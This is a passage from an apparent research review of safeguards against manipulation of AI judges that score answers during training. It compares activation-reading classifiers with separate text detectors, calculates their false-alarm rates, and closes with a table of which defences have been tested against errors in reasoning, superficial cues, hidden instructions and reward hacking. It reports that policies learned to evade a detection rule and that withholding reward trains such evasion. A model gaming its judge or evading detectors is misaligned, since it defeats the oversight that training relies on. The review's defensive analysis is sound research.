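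It also needs access to the judge's activations, which a developer who rents a judge from another company does not have. The judges in these experiments gave scores without reasoning first. In a reasoning judge, the bias might enter gradually as the rationale develops, so a single reading might miss it. Xu and colleagues changed activations to study the bias and do not propose this as a remedy.

### A separate detector for the text

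A separate detector reads the same text as the judge, needs no access to the judge's activations and can work with any judge. Xu and colleagues compared their classifier, which reads activations, with a language model that read only the text and had an AUROC of 0.63. The language model had no training for the task, so the comparison favours the classifier.

A trained text detector can do much better. The one in the self-blind-spot study did, though it had the easier task of telling manipulated answers from genuine ones. Classifiers that read activations did about equally well on a similar task, recognizing answers with a negative cue, with an AUROC of about 0.97. Both methods can therefore recognize familiar cues. Predicting whether a cue will change a particular score is harder, and activations may have an advantage there because they show how this particular judge responds.

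False alarms limit both methods when manipulation is rare. If 100 of 10,000 answers contain a manipulation, the text detector would flag about 95 of them and 990 genuine answers at its measured rates, so 91% of its warnings would be false. A developer could send the flagged answers to a human or a stronger judge, but withholding the reward from all of them would penalize many good answers.

Withholding the reward also trains the policy to evade the detector, much as policies got around the rule that Lyu and colleagues added against one pattern. A trained detector covers more patterns than such a rule, but its tests used fixed manipulations.

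In the table, "untested" means that no published test on judges seems to exist. The column on hidden instructions has the fewest results, although they are the easiest manipulation for an outsider to attempt.

| Safeguard | Errors in reasoning | Empty answers | Superficial cues | Hidden instructions | Reward hacking in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Helps when there is one right answer and the reference is correct | Not enough alone | Removed the effect of length; others untested | Untested | Did not prevent collapse |
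| Several judgments | Votes add little; pooling flaws helps | Mixed results when combined with reasoning | Untested | Untested | Eight verdicts from one judge did not prevent it |
| Training the judge against the failure | Rewards for sound rationales improve the reasons | Works for judges that answer at once; untested for reasoning judges | Helps, mostly with cues like those in training | Untested | Fewer wrong answers rewarded in small runs |
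| Reading activations | Useful signals found, but untested as a safeguard | Untested | Predicts lowered scores fairly well; inflated scores untested | Untested | Untested |
| Separate text detector | Does not see the judge's reasoning | A fixed list misses reworded phrases | Catches familiar cues, with false alarms | Tested on attacks against chatbots, not judges | Blocking one pattern failed; trained detectors untested |
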